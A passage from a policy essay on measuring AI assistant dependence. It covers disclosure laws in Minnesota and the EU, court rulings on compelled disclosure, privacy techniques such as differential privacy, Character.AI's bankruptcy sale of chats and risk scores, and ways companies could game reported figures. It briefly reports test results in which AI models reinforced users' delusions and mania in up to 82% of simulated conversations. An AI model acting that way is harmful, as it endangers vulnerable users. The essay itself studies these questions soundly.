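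The statute doesn't specify whether time spent means minutes per day or hours per month, how often a platform must update the figures, or whether to separate children from adults. Its figures also cover every account holder, active or not. If half of a platform's accounts are dormant, the 10th and 25th percentiles are zero, and the published 99th percentile is the 98th percentile of active users. A competitor with identical active users could report a higher 99th percentile just because it had deleted its dormant accounts.

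Platforms must also describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users. The only results they must report are how users engaged with content that was low in quality, unwanted or against the rules. A company that tested endless scrolling would have to describe the test, but it apparently wouldn't have to report that people stayed longer or slept less.

Minnesota's law probably doesn't cover ChatGPT. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *325M.31 Definitions*, a social media platform lets account holders create, share and view user-generated content, and social interaction, sharing or networking is a substantial purpose of the platform. User-generated content has to come from an account holder, and most of what a ChatGPT user reads comes from the model. The definition also excludes internet search providers. Character.AI is a harder case because its users share the characters they invent,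 although they mostly talk to the characters and not to each other. Legislators could extend the law to chatbots with one sentence, but their 2026 amendment, *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, didn't change the percentiles and added only an explanation of how platforms estimate age.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and Snap, sued on June 30, 2025, the day before the law took effect. MediaPost's *Minnesota Transparency Law Violates First Amendment, NetChoice Argues* quotes the complaint's main argument, that a platform's algorithms are editorial decisions, which the state can no more demand from a platform than from a newspaper. This argument targets the sections on ranking. NetChoice (2025) also argues that Minnesota is demanding data about users all over the world, an objection that applies directly to the percentiles. It is right about the scope, because "account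 holder" in the statute covers everyone, while "user" covers only people in Minnesota.

NetChoice's page on the case lists the complaint but no ruling. The attorney general can enforce the law in the meantime, though it is unclear whether any platform has posted its percentiles.

The Kids Online Safety Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require less disclosure. The version that senators reintroduced in 2025 would require large platforms to report the mean and median time that minors spend on them by day, week and month. It would add the age breakdown that Minnesota lacks, but neither average would reveal a few children who use a platform all night. The reporting duty would apply only to platforms that mainly host a community forum for users' own content, which again seems to leave out assistants.

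### Europe's rules and ChatGPT

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a Very Large Online Search Engine under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), though the act may cover only part of ChatGPT. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) calls the designation a first for an AI chatbot.

The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* explains that services declare their average monthly users in the EU, and that those with at least 45 million are designated for the strictest rules. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. That figure is useless for studying dependence, because it counts someone who looked up one train time the same as someone who uses the service all day.

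The duties that come with designation are more promising. A designated company must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, which, according to CyberInsider, include effects on physical and mental well-being. It must also pay for independent audits and give vetted researchers internal data for studying those risks. Other researchers may collect publicly accessible data.

Nothing in this list requires companies to report a specific statistic. Iyer complained that the DSA orders companies to assess risks without specifying how, so a company could write many pages on well-being without giving any figure for heavy use. The Commission can object afterwards, though it would have been simpler to require specific figures at the start. In preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026, it criticized the company for disregarding indicators of compulsive use, such as the time minors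 spend on the app at night and how often people open it. AI companies could easily calculate both for their assistants.

A larger uncertainty is whether the duties cover ordinary conversation with ChatGPT. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering ChatGPT's search function but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the question is still open. The Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service, and the decision doesn't appear to separate its functions. OpenAI must assess risks from the search engine and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could be one of those systems.

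The widower who talks about his wife every night is probably not searching the web. On the narrow reading, OpenAI could assess only the mental health risks of search results, which would leave him out, and a researcher's request for data on overnight conversations could be refused. On the broad reading, researchers could request the distribution of time spent, persistence, or nights without a long break.

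The designation has not produced any data yet, and the duties apply only from January 2027. Companies can wait until after the yearly audit to publish their risk assessments, and they can remove confidential parts.

### A linked study from Facebook

Facebook once published more than any of these laws would have required. For *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019), its researchers Justin Cheng, Moira Burke and Elena Goetz Davis surveyed about 20,000 American users and matched their answers to records of their activity on the site. They counted use as problematic when a person reported both a lack of control over their use and a serious effect on their life, such as on sleep, work or relationships. This definition is nearly the same as the two-part test for pathological dependence. An estimated 3.1% of Facebook's American users met the researchers' definition.

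Those users spent more time on Facebook than others, particularly at night. They spent a larger share of that time on people's profiles and a smaller share on the News Feed, and they messaged friends more often. They were more likely to be young, male, and going through a major event such as a breakup.

That last result makes the others harder to interpret. A man whose girlfriend has just left him may stay up late looking at her profile, and his log would show late nights and many profile views whether Facebook caused his distress or he turned to Facebook because of it. The study compared people at a single point in time, so it couldn't tell which came first. It also found that people with problematic use considered Facebook more valuable to their lives than other people did, so a satisfaction survey would have missed them.

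An assistant company could copy the design almost unchanged. OpenAI's 2024 survey of voice users would have produced a comparable estimate if it had also asked about control and harm. The company would then need to look for the equivalent of profile views, a logged activity that distinguishes people in difficulty from enthusiastic users. Nobody outside the companies can guess which activity would do this.

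### What leaks and lawsuits added

Facebook published the 3.1% estimate, but a higher one became public only through leaked documents. Citing those documents, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that the company's researchers had found about one user in eight reporting compulsive use that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships, which is four times the published rate. Both figures may be right, since differences in the wording and the population surveyed could account for a gap of that size.

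Thousands of plaintiffs, including families, school districts and states, have sued social media companies over addiction, and the companies must hand over internal records in pre-trial discovery. Filings that became public in November 2025 describe Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta, Facebook's parent company, had people stop using Facebook for a week. According to the plaintiffs, those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then dropped the research without publishing it. Meta says it did so because the study's method was flawed.

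Participants in a study like this know they have given something up, as they did in the 2026 experiment with ChatGPT users, and that may have affected the findings. Outsiders could judge whether it did if they had the study. Minnesota's law wouldn't have helped much here, because it doesn't ask platforms to report results on loneliness.

The first of these cases reached juries in 2026. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their products had addicted her as a child. The same month, Minnesota won the right to proceed with its own suit, which accuses TikTok of drawing young users into excessive use through the app's design (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok*, 2026). In the dispute over warning labels, the office's *Brief in Support of Defendants'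 Motion to Dismiss* (2026) compares the platforms to tobacco companies and alleges that they know of the dangers from internal studies.

Legal discovery is a poor substitute for regular disclosure. It comes years late, the lawyers choose the most damaging documents, and a verdict about one plaintiff doesn't show how common the problem is. Still, the record makes it hard to rely on voluntary publication. Facebook was capable of excellent research on dependence, but it published only the results it chose to. Other companies may also have learned from the leaks that it is safer not to do such research. A law that only made companies publish their existing research would strengthen that incentive, but a law that prescribed the survey, the sample and the date would not.

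### The free speech objection

In the United States, a law like that would probably end up in court. The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak, and it covers companies. The outcome usually depends on how strictly the judge examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, the state has to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Few laws pass. A much more lenient test, from the Supreme Court case *Zauderer*, applies when the state makes a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information as part of its commercial speech, which usually means speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement.

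In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a California law that made social media companies report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, misinformation and several other categories. California called this a transparency measure, and a lower court had applied the gentler test. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that a company reporting what it counts as hate speech is giving an opinion on a political dispute. It said that customers might find the opinion useful, but that this doesn't make it commercial speech, just as customers' interest in managers' political affiliations wouldn't make a forced disclosure of them commercial speech. The court applied strict scrutiny and ordered a preliminary injunction to suspend the reporting requirement while the case continued.

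The suspended provisions included a requirement that companies report how many posts they had flagged or removed in each category, because those counts depended on the suspended definitions. The court distinguished this from a Texas law that required "high-level statistics" about moderation without mentioning controversial topics. Another appeals court had upheld the Texas law's disclosure rules under the gentler test, but the Supreme Court later set that ruling aside on other grounds.

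Courts can block even a requirement to disclose neutral counts. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part & Den. in Part Mot. for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) blocked one section of SB 976, a California law on addictive feeds. That section required platforms to state each year how many minors used them, how many of those had a parent's consent for a personalized feed, and how many had the law's protective settings switched on.

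Although those numbers were factual, the judge held that the more lenient test did not apply. That test covers only commercial speech, and the judge found that the figures were neither advertisements nor of much interest to someone choosing a platform, since they described users' behavior rather than the company's product. The law also required companies to speak about particular subjects, which made it content-based and triggered strict scrutiny. It failed because the judge saw no reason why publishing the number of minors would reduce their use or the harm from it.

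In the same order, the judge accepted that California had evidence of harm to minors, from both experimental and correlational studies. So the state lost because it had not adequately linked the disclosure to that harm.

Later decisions have gone in both directions. The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the appeal in the SB 976 case, applied strict scrutiny even to a default setting that hid the number of likes on a post. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that would have made platforms tell minors about social media's effects on their health, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). That ruling is on appeal, and NetChoice (2026) cites it in a separate challenge to Minnesota's warning labels. Minnesota argues that the labels regulate commercial speech, according to MLex's *Minnesota moves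 to dismiss amended US court challenge to social media warnings* (2026).

In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a case about a different California law, the Ninth Circuit lifted an injunction against an age-estimation rule because NetChoice had challenged the rule in all its applications without a developed record of how it would work. The ruling may not help states defend a requirement to publish usage statistics. *X Corp.* allowed a challenge to every application of a reporting duty because the duty raised the same issue for every company, and a required percentile table would too.

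### A percentile table and a count of dependent users

Suppose a state required assistant companies to publish Minnesota's eight percentiles of time spent. The table would express no view on anything, so it falls on the factual side of the line drawn in *X Corp.* A judge who followed the SB 976 order would nevertheless say that it describes users' behaviour, isn't commercial speech, and must survive strict scrutiny. (Minnesota is outside the Ninth Circuit, so its judges are free to disagree. California's count of crisis referrals has no such protection.)

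The state could answer that buyers learn more about a product from time spent than from the number of minors who use it. Parents choosing an assistant might well want to know that one child in a hundred talks to it for five hours a day. The state would also need to explain how the table reduces harm, and its best explanation is probably that regulators could use a jump in the top percentiles to decide where to look. This case is reasonable, but a company's lawyers would rightly point out that heavy use doesn't show dependence.

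A requirement to report the "number of dependent users" would be much harder to defend. Researchers still dispute the condition itself, and a company that reported 400,000 dependent users would be saying that its product harms 400,000 people. Like the number of posts flagged as misinformation, the figure looks like a simple count but depends on a disputed judgment. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit ruled against another disclosure, California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because experts disagreed about whether glyphosate causes cancer.

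The required disclosure could be worded more narrowly. A company might report that 2.1% of a random sample said they had tried and failed to cut down, and that 1.4% said their use had seriously harmed their work, health or relationships (both figures are invented). It would then be reporting people's answers, with the questions printed alongside, and could add that it doubts the answers indicate addiction. A judge might still object to forcing a company to run a survey.

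The state could avoid much of that objection by doing the survey itself. A health agency or a university could ask a random sample of the public about their use of assistants and publish the results under its own name, so no company would have to say anything about dependence. But the answers could not be linked to usage logs unless respondents donated their chat histories. To get the logs from the companies, the state would again have to compel disclosure, but the companies would give the data to researchers in confidence, and the state would not be dictating what they say.

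## Privacy limits on measuring and sharing

Measuring dependence can invade users' privacy in several ways, and researchers who keep a company's data confidential prevent only one of them. Suppose a company wants to count users like the student who cannot choose a course without asking an AI assistant. It first has to scan conversations, including those of people who only wanted a recipe, for signs of dependence. It then stores a label such as "possibly dependent" with the student's account. Finally, it releases a statistic in which she may be one case among a million.

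Most privacy promises concern what is published. OpenAI sums up its Signals series as "We share patterns, not people". Three of the five safeguards in its launch report limit what it publishes: no message text, no figures for small groups, and random noise added to the statistics. The fourth covers scanning, which automated systems do after OpenAI removes identifying details, and the fifth excludes some users. OpenAI lists no limit on how long it keeps the labels. A national percentage is very unlikely to hurt a user, but a label beside her name could if an employee, a hacker or a future owner of the company found it.

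### Scanning without human readers

A company can estimate a rate by scanning only a random sample of its users. With a sample of about 256,000, it could usually estimate a rate of 0.15% to within a tenth of its value, leaving aside classifier errors. On a service with 900 million users, that is about one person in 3,500. The company needs to scan everyone only if it wants to find and help each affected person, as OpenAI does when it looks for signs of danger.

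OpenAI's 2024 study of voice users shows how a company can label conversations without anyone reading them. A language model answered five broad questions about each English transcript, covering loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and dependence. If it answered yes to any of these, it then answered related questions from a set of 20 narrower ones, such as whether the user feared addiction or was distressed when ChatGPT was unavailable. The study stored the answers but not the text.

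However, to follow people over time, Phang and colleagues linked the labels and the survey replies to the same internal user identifier. They didn't use the identifier to add any other information. Even so, a table of these labels and replies can be more revealing than the chats, because a stranger might have to read chats for hours to learn that someone fears addiction, while a column of labels shows it at once.

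Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024, reports on groups of conversations rather than individual ones. Claude summarizes each conversation without identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. Clio then drops any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information. An analyst might see that many people ask whether to leave a partner, but not who they are.

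Clio is well suited to finding out what people talk about but less suited to measuring dependence, because its minimum group sizes remove rare patterns and a group of conversations doesn't show how one person's use developed. Its privacy protection also depends on Claude following instructions, which is a sensible precaution but not a mathematical guarantee.

If no one reads the conversations, a company can't find out how often its automated labels are wrong. It could ask a few thousand users for permission to have clinicians read theirs. Those who agreed would not be typical users, but the company could learn about labeling errors while reading chats only with permission.

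### When a label becomes health data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to health data, which it defines as personal data that reveal something about a person's physical or mental condition. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, considers a computer's guess that somebody gambles too much to be health data, according to the *Guide relatif aux traitements des données personnelles* (2026), which the French gambling regulator, ANJ, prepared with the CNIL.

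According to the CNIL, data can become health data when someone combines them to draw a conclusion about a person's health. A list of bets is normally not health data, but the label "excessive gambler" is, because it may reveal an addiction. This applies even though the gambling operator isn't making a medical diagnosis. By the same reasoning, the times when a student uses an assistant would usually be ordinary personal data, but the label "possibly dependent" would be health data.

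The GDPR forbids processing health data unless an exception applies. Gambling operators in France have one because the law requires them to identify excessive gamblers, and preventing excessive gambling is an important public interest. They must still assess the risks to players' privacy, limit access to the file to staff who need it, and log who opens it and when. Before an operator restricts someone's play, an employee must examine the case rather than just approve the algorithm's result.

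The operator may use the label to stop sending a player promotions, but not to target the player. If a relative calls to warn about a player, ANJ recommends noting only the general nature of the problem, such as "family conflict". The operator may not even confirm to the relative that the player is a customer.

Players can see their own risk level and dispute it if the data behind it are wrong or incomplete. However, they cannot have the record erased. Online operators keep it for six years after the account closes, partly because they must be able to prove to the regulator, or to a player who sues, that they did their duty. Assistant companies could face the same conflict, because an auditor can check old labels only if the company still has them.

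The French solution doesn't transfer easily to assistants. Betting records rarely include health information, and the guide treats a player who sends in a psychiatrist's letter as an exception. People tell chatbots about their diagnoses every day, so the raw conversations contain a lot of health data. More importantly, assistant companies have no comparable legal duty to identify dependent users, so they can't rely on the gambling operators' justification. They could instead ask for explicit consent. The GDPR also allows processing for research and statistics where EU or national law provides for it, with safeguards.

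The GDPR applies to the scanning and storage of personal data needed to produce a total, even if the total itself is truly anonymous and therefore exempt. A company asked for a figure for dependence could refuse on these privacy grounds, perhaps sincerely. A legislator who wants the figure should write permission to produce it, along with the safeguards, into the law that requires it.

### Character.AI's records

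Stored labels can outlast the reason for making them. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company then proposed to sell its platform and the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

Forty-two attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. Each chat is linked to a profile and an IP address, along with risk scores for users whom Character.AI had flagged, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Character.AI had told users that it would not sell their personal information. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data.

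Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the initial bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed the day before Character.AI selected it. Character.AI also asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial sponsor confidential.

Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on December 2, the company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said the new owner will run the service and needs the records so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chats. It also said that accounts and data belonging to users under 18 would not transfer. The court must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

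Leaving out minors' accounts is an improvement, but a 19-year-old woman who confided in a chatbot at 16 presumably now has an adult account. The attorneys general had objected to the sale of chats that people wrote as minors, which would include hers. The announcement doesn't mention the risk scores.

Character.AI presumably created those scores to make its service safer, but they became an asset that a bankrupt company could sell. A privacy policy is weak protection in a bankruptcy, and deleting the scores protects users much better.

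How soon a company can delete the labels on flagged users depends on the statistic. For a weekly rate, it can count the flagged users and delete the labels the same day. To learn whether the same people are still flagged six months later, it has to keep the labels for six months. It could reduce the privacy risk by following only the sample of 256,000 users, of whom about 384 would be flagged in the first week at a rate of 0.15%. It would store their labels under random codes, keep the list matching codes to accounts separately, and destroy both the labels and the list after an auditor had checked the result.

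### Minimum group sizes and added noise

The simplest way to protect people in a published table is to leave out small groups. If a company publishes nothing about groups under 50, nobody can look up the three flagged users in a village. But readers can sometimes recover a hidden number by subtraction. If the company reports that 612 teenagers in a region showed signs of dependence, and the figures for all but one of the region's states add up to 572, the missing state had 40.

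A minimum group size doesn't always protect privacy. Suppose a school has 60 pupils who use an assistant, and the company reports that all 60 used it after midnight. The group meets the minimum, but anyone who knows that a certain pupil uses the assistant can tell that the pupil used it after midnight.

Differential privacy deals with both problems by adding calibrated random noise to hide whether any one person's data was included. The strength of the protection depends on a number called ε (epsilon), with smaller values giving more protection. Including a person's data can multiply or divide the probability of any result the company publishes by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including the student changes that probability by at most about 10.5%.

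To publish a count, the company adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and has a scale of 1/ε. That scale is large enough because one person can change a count by at most one. The chance that the noise exceeds some size t, in either direction, is:

chance = e^(−ε × t)

Setting the chance to 5% gives t = ln(20) ÷ ε, or about 3 ÷ ε. With ε = 0.1, the noise changes the count by less than about 30 in 95% of cases. The table applies this to four counts, the last two from the invented survey described earlier, with 1,000 people in each band of use.

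| What the company counts | True count | Range of 95% of published counts |
|---|---|---|
| Users with crisis signals (0.15% of 900 million) | 1,350,000 | 1,349,970 to 1,350,030 |
| Dependent teenagers in one state | 40 | 10 to 70 |
| Dependent people among 1,000 surveyed users, over 3 hours a day | 119 | 89 to 149 |
| Dependent people among 1,000 surveyed users, under 1 hour a day | 3 | −27 to 33 |

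Privacy thus doesn't justify withholding a national total, since the classifier's errors would be thousands of times larger than the noise. For the 40 teenagers, the noise makes the figure useless. The linked survey falls between these cases, because it would still show that dependence is common among the heaviest users, but not whether it exists among the lightest. Since outsiders rarely know who took part in the survey, a company could reasonably choose ε = 1 for it, which keeps most errors under three.

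Repeated releases weaken the protection. If the company published a count of the same 40 teenagers every week for a year with fresh noise each time, the errors would largely cancel out, and anyone who averaged the 52 figures would usually get within four of the true number. In general, the values of ε add up, so 52 releases at 0.1 each have a total ε of up to 5.2. A single release is at most 1.105 times as likely with the student's data as without it, but the full series could be e^5.2, or about 181, times as likely.

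To keep the total for the year at 0.1, the company would have to add 52 times as much noise every week, producing errors of up to about 1,560, which is still only about 0.1% of 1.35 million. Breakdowns have a similar effect. Tables by state, by age and by model each use up some of the student's protection, because she appears in all three. Separate counts for 50 states use up no more than a single count would, because she lives in only one state.

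Time spent is harder to protect than a count, because one person can change the total by up to 1,440 minutes a day. Suppose a state has 2,000 teenage users who average 20 minutes a day, or 40,000 minutes in total. With ε = 0.1, the noise could reach about 43,000 minutes, more than the true total.

The usual way to reduce the noise is to cap what each person can contribute. A cap of three hours a day reduces it to about 5,400 minutes, but someone who spends 12 hours a day then counts as spending three. That makes a cap a poor choice for studying dependence, because it hides the heaviest users. Counting how many people fall in each band of use would be better. Each person is in only one band, so the noise stays under about 30 people.

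In 2020 Facebook gave approved academics a dataset on about 38 million web links, with noise added to the counts of how many people had viewed, clicked or shared each one to protect users' privacy. For unpopular links the noise could be larger than the count, and some counts came out negative. Georgina Evans and Gary King, who developed methods for analyzing the data, warned that noise can also bias results. If an AI company published noisy counts of dependent teenagers in each state, and the true counts varied between states about as much as the noise, a researcher using them to predict school absences would find a relationship about half as strong as the real one.

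Researchers can correct for the noise a company adds to its data if they know how much it added. OpenAI gave neither ε nor the minimum group size in its launch report for Signals. It could publish both without weakening privacy, since differential privacy is designed to work even when everyone knows the method.

### Users left out of the figures

Leaving people out of a sample is another way to protect their privacy, but it can distort a statistic much more than adding noise does. If OpenAI produced a dependence figure from the Signals sample, which excludes declared under-18s and people who refused to let it train on their data, the figure could be too high or too low.

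An estimate of problematic reliance that leaves out teenagers and people who refuse to let their conversations be used for training could easily be too low or too high. Teenagers may find it harder than adults to stop using an assistant, and people who confide in one every night have good reason to refuse training, so leaving out these groups could make the estimate too low. But lawyers and programmers also refuse because their work is confidential, and leaving them out could make it too high, since many of them may be heavy users without any problem. The rates and shares in this table are invented.

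| Group | Share of users | Rate of dependence, case 1 | Rate of dependence, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 70% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Declared under 18 | 10% | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| Refused training | 20% | 0.20% | 0.02% |
| All users | 100% | 0.16% | 0.084% |

OpenAI would publish 0.10% in both cases, although the true rate would be 60% higher in the first and 16% lower in the second. The trend could also be misleading. If a news story about privacy led many anxious people to refuse to let their conversations be used for training, measured dependence would fall even though nobody had recovered. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 19 would stay in the sample and be counted as an adult.

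At a minimum, a company should report how many users it left out and why. It could also publish time-spent bands for the excluded groups, since counting minutes doesn't require reading anyone's messages. Users who refuse to let a company train on their chats may not be refusing to be counted, but the company should ask them before it scans those chats for signs of illness. For minors, a separate survey with parents' consent would be better than reporting nothing, although children might answer less honestly if they thought their parents would see the results.

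### Access to individual histories

Adding noise can't make one person's usage history safe to publish and still useful. If a company released a year of timestamps with the names removed, a man who remembered three nights when his former girlfriend was up talking to a chatbot could probably find her in the file, and then see when she used the chatbot for the rest of the year. Enough noise to prevent this would also hide whether she slept. Her conversations would be even easier to recognize, because they might mention him, her job or her street.

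Individual histories have to stay in a secure environment, such as the data clean rooms that CDT proposed. The company would attach the survey answers, replace names with codes, and provide times and labels instead of text where those were enough. Researchers, including those vetted under the EU's Digital Services Act, would run their analyses inside and take out only tables that someone had checked for small groups. This protects the released data well, but it creates another store of sensitive records, so the researchers' copy needs a deletion date too.

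A company could avoid some of these difficulties by asking people at the end of a survey for permission to link their answers to their usage records for the next six months. Explicit consent would also give the company a basis under the GDPR for handling health data. The company should publish the refusal rate for each band of use, as it should for the survey itself.

Users can also donate their chat histories directly to researchers, as participants in some studies of ChatGPT have done. The most private version would run the classifier on the donor's own computer and send researchers only a few figures, such as hours of use per night and the number of weeks with signs of distress, which the donor could check first. This would also protect the privacy of friends and relatives who appear in the chats but never agreed to take part.

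People who donate their chat histories can supply records from ChatGPT, Claude and a companion app together, which none of the companies can do alone. Donated histories can't show how common dependence is, but even a few hundred donors could show how often someone who seems to have cut down on one assistant has only switched to another.

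## Whether published figures can be checked and compared

A figure that protects everyone's privacy can still mislead. The company chooses what to count, can change its method, and knows that reporters will read the result. The case for making it publish regularly anyway has four premises:

1. Companies hold facts about how people use assistants that outsiders can't reconstruct.
2. Those facts help to show how many people an assistant harms.
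3. Companies won't publish them regularly, in comparable form, unless they have to.
4. Regular publication would lead companies or regulators to reduce the harm by enough to justify the cost.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, has called for recurring reports. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that AI companies should publish transparency reports on how people use their products. On the industry's side, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, also favours transparency. Ambrose wants more money for research and industry best practices, but opposes legal time limits and talk of "addiction".

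Researchers have so far asked for less than Adler has. The AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) announced the results of a meeting of psychologists and civil society leaders in North Carolina that October. The attendees named seven urgent research areas, including overreliance and dependency, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026). Their plan includes shared research infrastructure, coordination with industry and a literature review that they will keep updating. None of this would require companies to hand over any records. Experts at a World Health Organization workshop in January came closer when they recommended tracking long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence.

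### What outsiders can find out alone

Outsiders can already test assistants without any company's usage figures. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, simulated over 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and 157 invented users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The rate at which the newest models reinforced delusions and mania ranged from roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and some other models of its generation. Every model was tested on the same invented users, so the simulation compares companies more fairly than real conversations could.

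In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues scored ten models on 809 measures of how they treat people. The team includes Ravi Iyer, who helped design Minnesota's percentile law. The models did worst at supporting users' own learning and skills, where they avoided undesirable behaviour in only 16.3% of evaluations. This suggests a risk of cognitive dependence that crisis tests would miss.

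But these tests measure how assistants behave, and the harm also depends on who uses them. Suppose one model reinforces delusions in 2% of cases and 500,000 deluded people talk to it, while another does so in 36% of cases but has only 1,000 such users. The safer model would reinforce the delusions of 10,000 people, and the other those of 360. Only the companies can supply these user numbers. Transluce relied on anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real mental health conversations to make its invented users realistic.

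Another objection is that the companies don't have the facts either. Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a partner in the October meeting, said that even the companies do not understand the psychological damage their products can cause. She may well be right, but this strengthens the case for a legal duty, because the companies have the timestamps and can survey their users, so they could find out much of what they don't know.

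The second premise holds only if the facts include users' own answers about control and harm, because hours of use are a weak guide to either. Ambrose's complaint about the "addiction" narrative is a reason to collect those answers. If they showed that very few users had lost control, ITIF would have much better evidence for its view.

In October 2025, Platformer hoped that OpenAI would update its estimates of distress and attachment within six months or a year. More than 13 months later, it has not. OpenAI did add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models, but those tests score the model's replies and don't count the users affected. Platformer also suspected that some companies would eventually see emotional dependence as evidence that their product was working as intended. Such companies would be unlikely to publish figures on it voluntarily.

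### Whether publication changes anything

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. OpenAI describes its safety work as a cycle of defining a problem, measuring it, checking the definitions with experts, reducing the risk and measuring again. It estimates that this cut the rate of inadequate replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80%. But OpenAI had done the measuring and most of the fixing before it published anything, so the episode is evidence that measuring helps, but little evidence that publishing does.

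Publishing figures should matter more when the remedy would hurt the company's business. Improving replies to people in crisis costs little, but a change that led a million people to spend an hour less with the assistant each day would be much harder to get past the managers responsible for growth. A published figure that kept rising would help whoever was arguing for that change.

Publishing a figure might not help enough. Facebook's estimate that 3.1% of its American users had a problem appeared only once, so readers had no trend to follow, and nobody had to respond to it. It is also unclear which American regulator would respond to a figure about assistants. The Food and Drug Administration has not authorized any chatbot for mental health care, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from Congress's audit office. Companies also don't sell general assistants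 as medical products.

A law could deal with this by requiring companies to respond when the figure worsens. For example, if the share of users reporting both failed attempts to cut down and serious harm rose by more than the margin of error in two consecutive reports, the company would have 90 days to explain the rise and say what it would change. The regulator could reject a poor explanation. Without such a rule, the case for compulsory disclosure depends on the hope that embarrassment will be enough to make companies act.

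### Punishing the company that looks

Suppose two companies each have 2,000 dependent users per million. One sends out a careful, confidential questionnaire, and 70% of its dependent users report their difficulties. The other includes a vague question in a satisfaction survey, and only 20% report theirs. The first company publishes a rate of 0.14% and the second 0.04%, so the more honest company appears three and a half times as harmful. This comparison would probably lead it to make its next questionnaire vaguer.

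This objection is strong against voluntary disclosure but much weaker against a law that requires the same survey of every company. An independent count, like the one France's gambling regulator compares with operators' reports, would also make it embarrassing for a company to publish a suspiciously low figure.

Lawsuits are a harder problem to solve, because plaintiffs could present a company's report as an admission. The US Congress dealt with a similar problem when it wanted states to identify their most dangerous stretches of road and crossings. States feared that crash victims would use the lists against them in court, so Congress barred the lists as evidence. A disclosure law could give the same protection to figures that companies report honestly.

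The protection would have to be narrow. Social media companies' internal research reached the public largely through leaks and lawsuits, and a broad protection would have kept more of it hidden. The protection should cover only the figures a company has filed with the regulator, so that reporting its research is safer than withholding it. It should not cover the company's emails, its chat logs or what it did after seeing the figures.

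Some people worry that publishing figures could cause panic, since OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning or intent reached readers without a baseline. A fixed format that includes the margin of error, earlier figures and the rate among similar non-users would help. Withholding figures hasn't prevented alarm either, as Hashad was already describing a "public health emergency" in October without the companies' figures.

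### How to improve a figure without helping anyone

A company that has to report the share of sessions longer than an hour could show a "take a breather" screen at 55 minutes and start a new session when the user dismisses it. The reported share would fall to zero even if people used the assistant as much as before. Total minutes per person per day are harder to manipulate, because splitting a session does not change the total.

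Companies can inflate the denominator just as easily. If 1,000 of an assistant's 100,000 users are dependent, the rate is 1%. If the company then adds the assistant to a popular search page and another 100,000 people try it once, the rate falls to 0.5%. The law should require companies to report the number of dependent users as well as the rate, and the rate among people who used the assistant on, say, at least four days that month.

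Figures based on what users write have a subtler weakness, because the assistant influences what they write. OpenAI's example of a good reply to someone who prefers talking to AI gently reminds them of the value of other people. A user who keeps getting that reminder may stop mentioning the preference, and a classifier would then count one fewer attached user. But the example also ends by asking what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier or better, which, as Platformer pointed out, invites the user to say more. A change in how the model replies could therefore raise or lower the figure even if attachment stayed the same. Having users answer a questionnaire outside the conversation avoids most of this problem.

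A company shouldn't be able to change a threshold without telling the regulator first and reporting the result under both the old and new thresholds.

### When the definition has to change

OpenAI has warned that its later measurements may not be directly comparable with its first ones. Forbidding changes to the methods would be unreasonable, because clinicians learn more, people start using different words to express despair, and a classifier not updated since 2025 will miss more and more cases.

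As with Britain's slots sessions, the remedy is to run both methods on the same users in the same period. In this invented series, the company changes its method in the second half-year:

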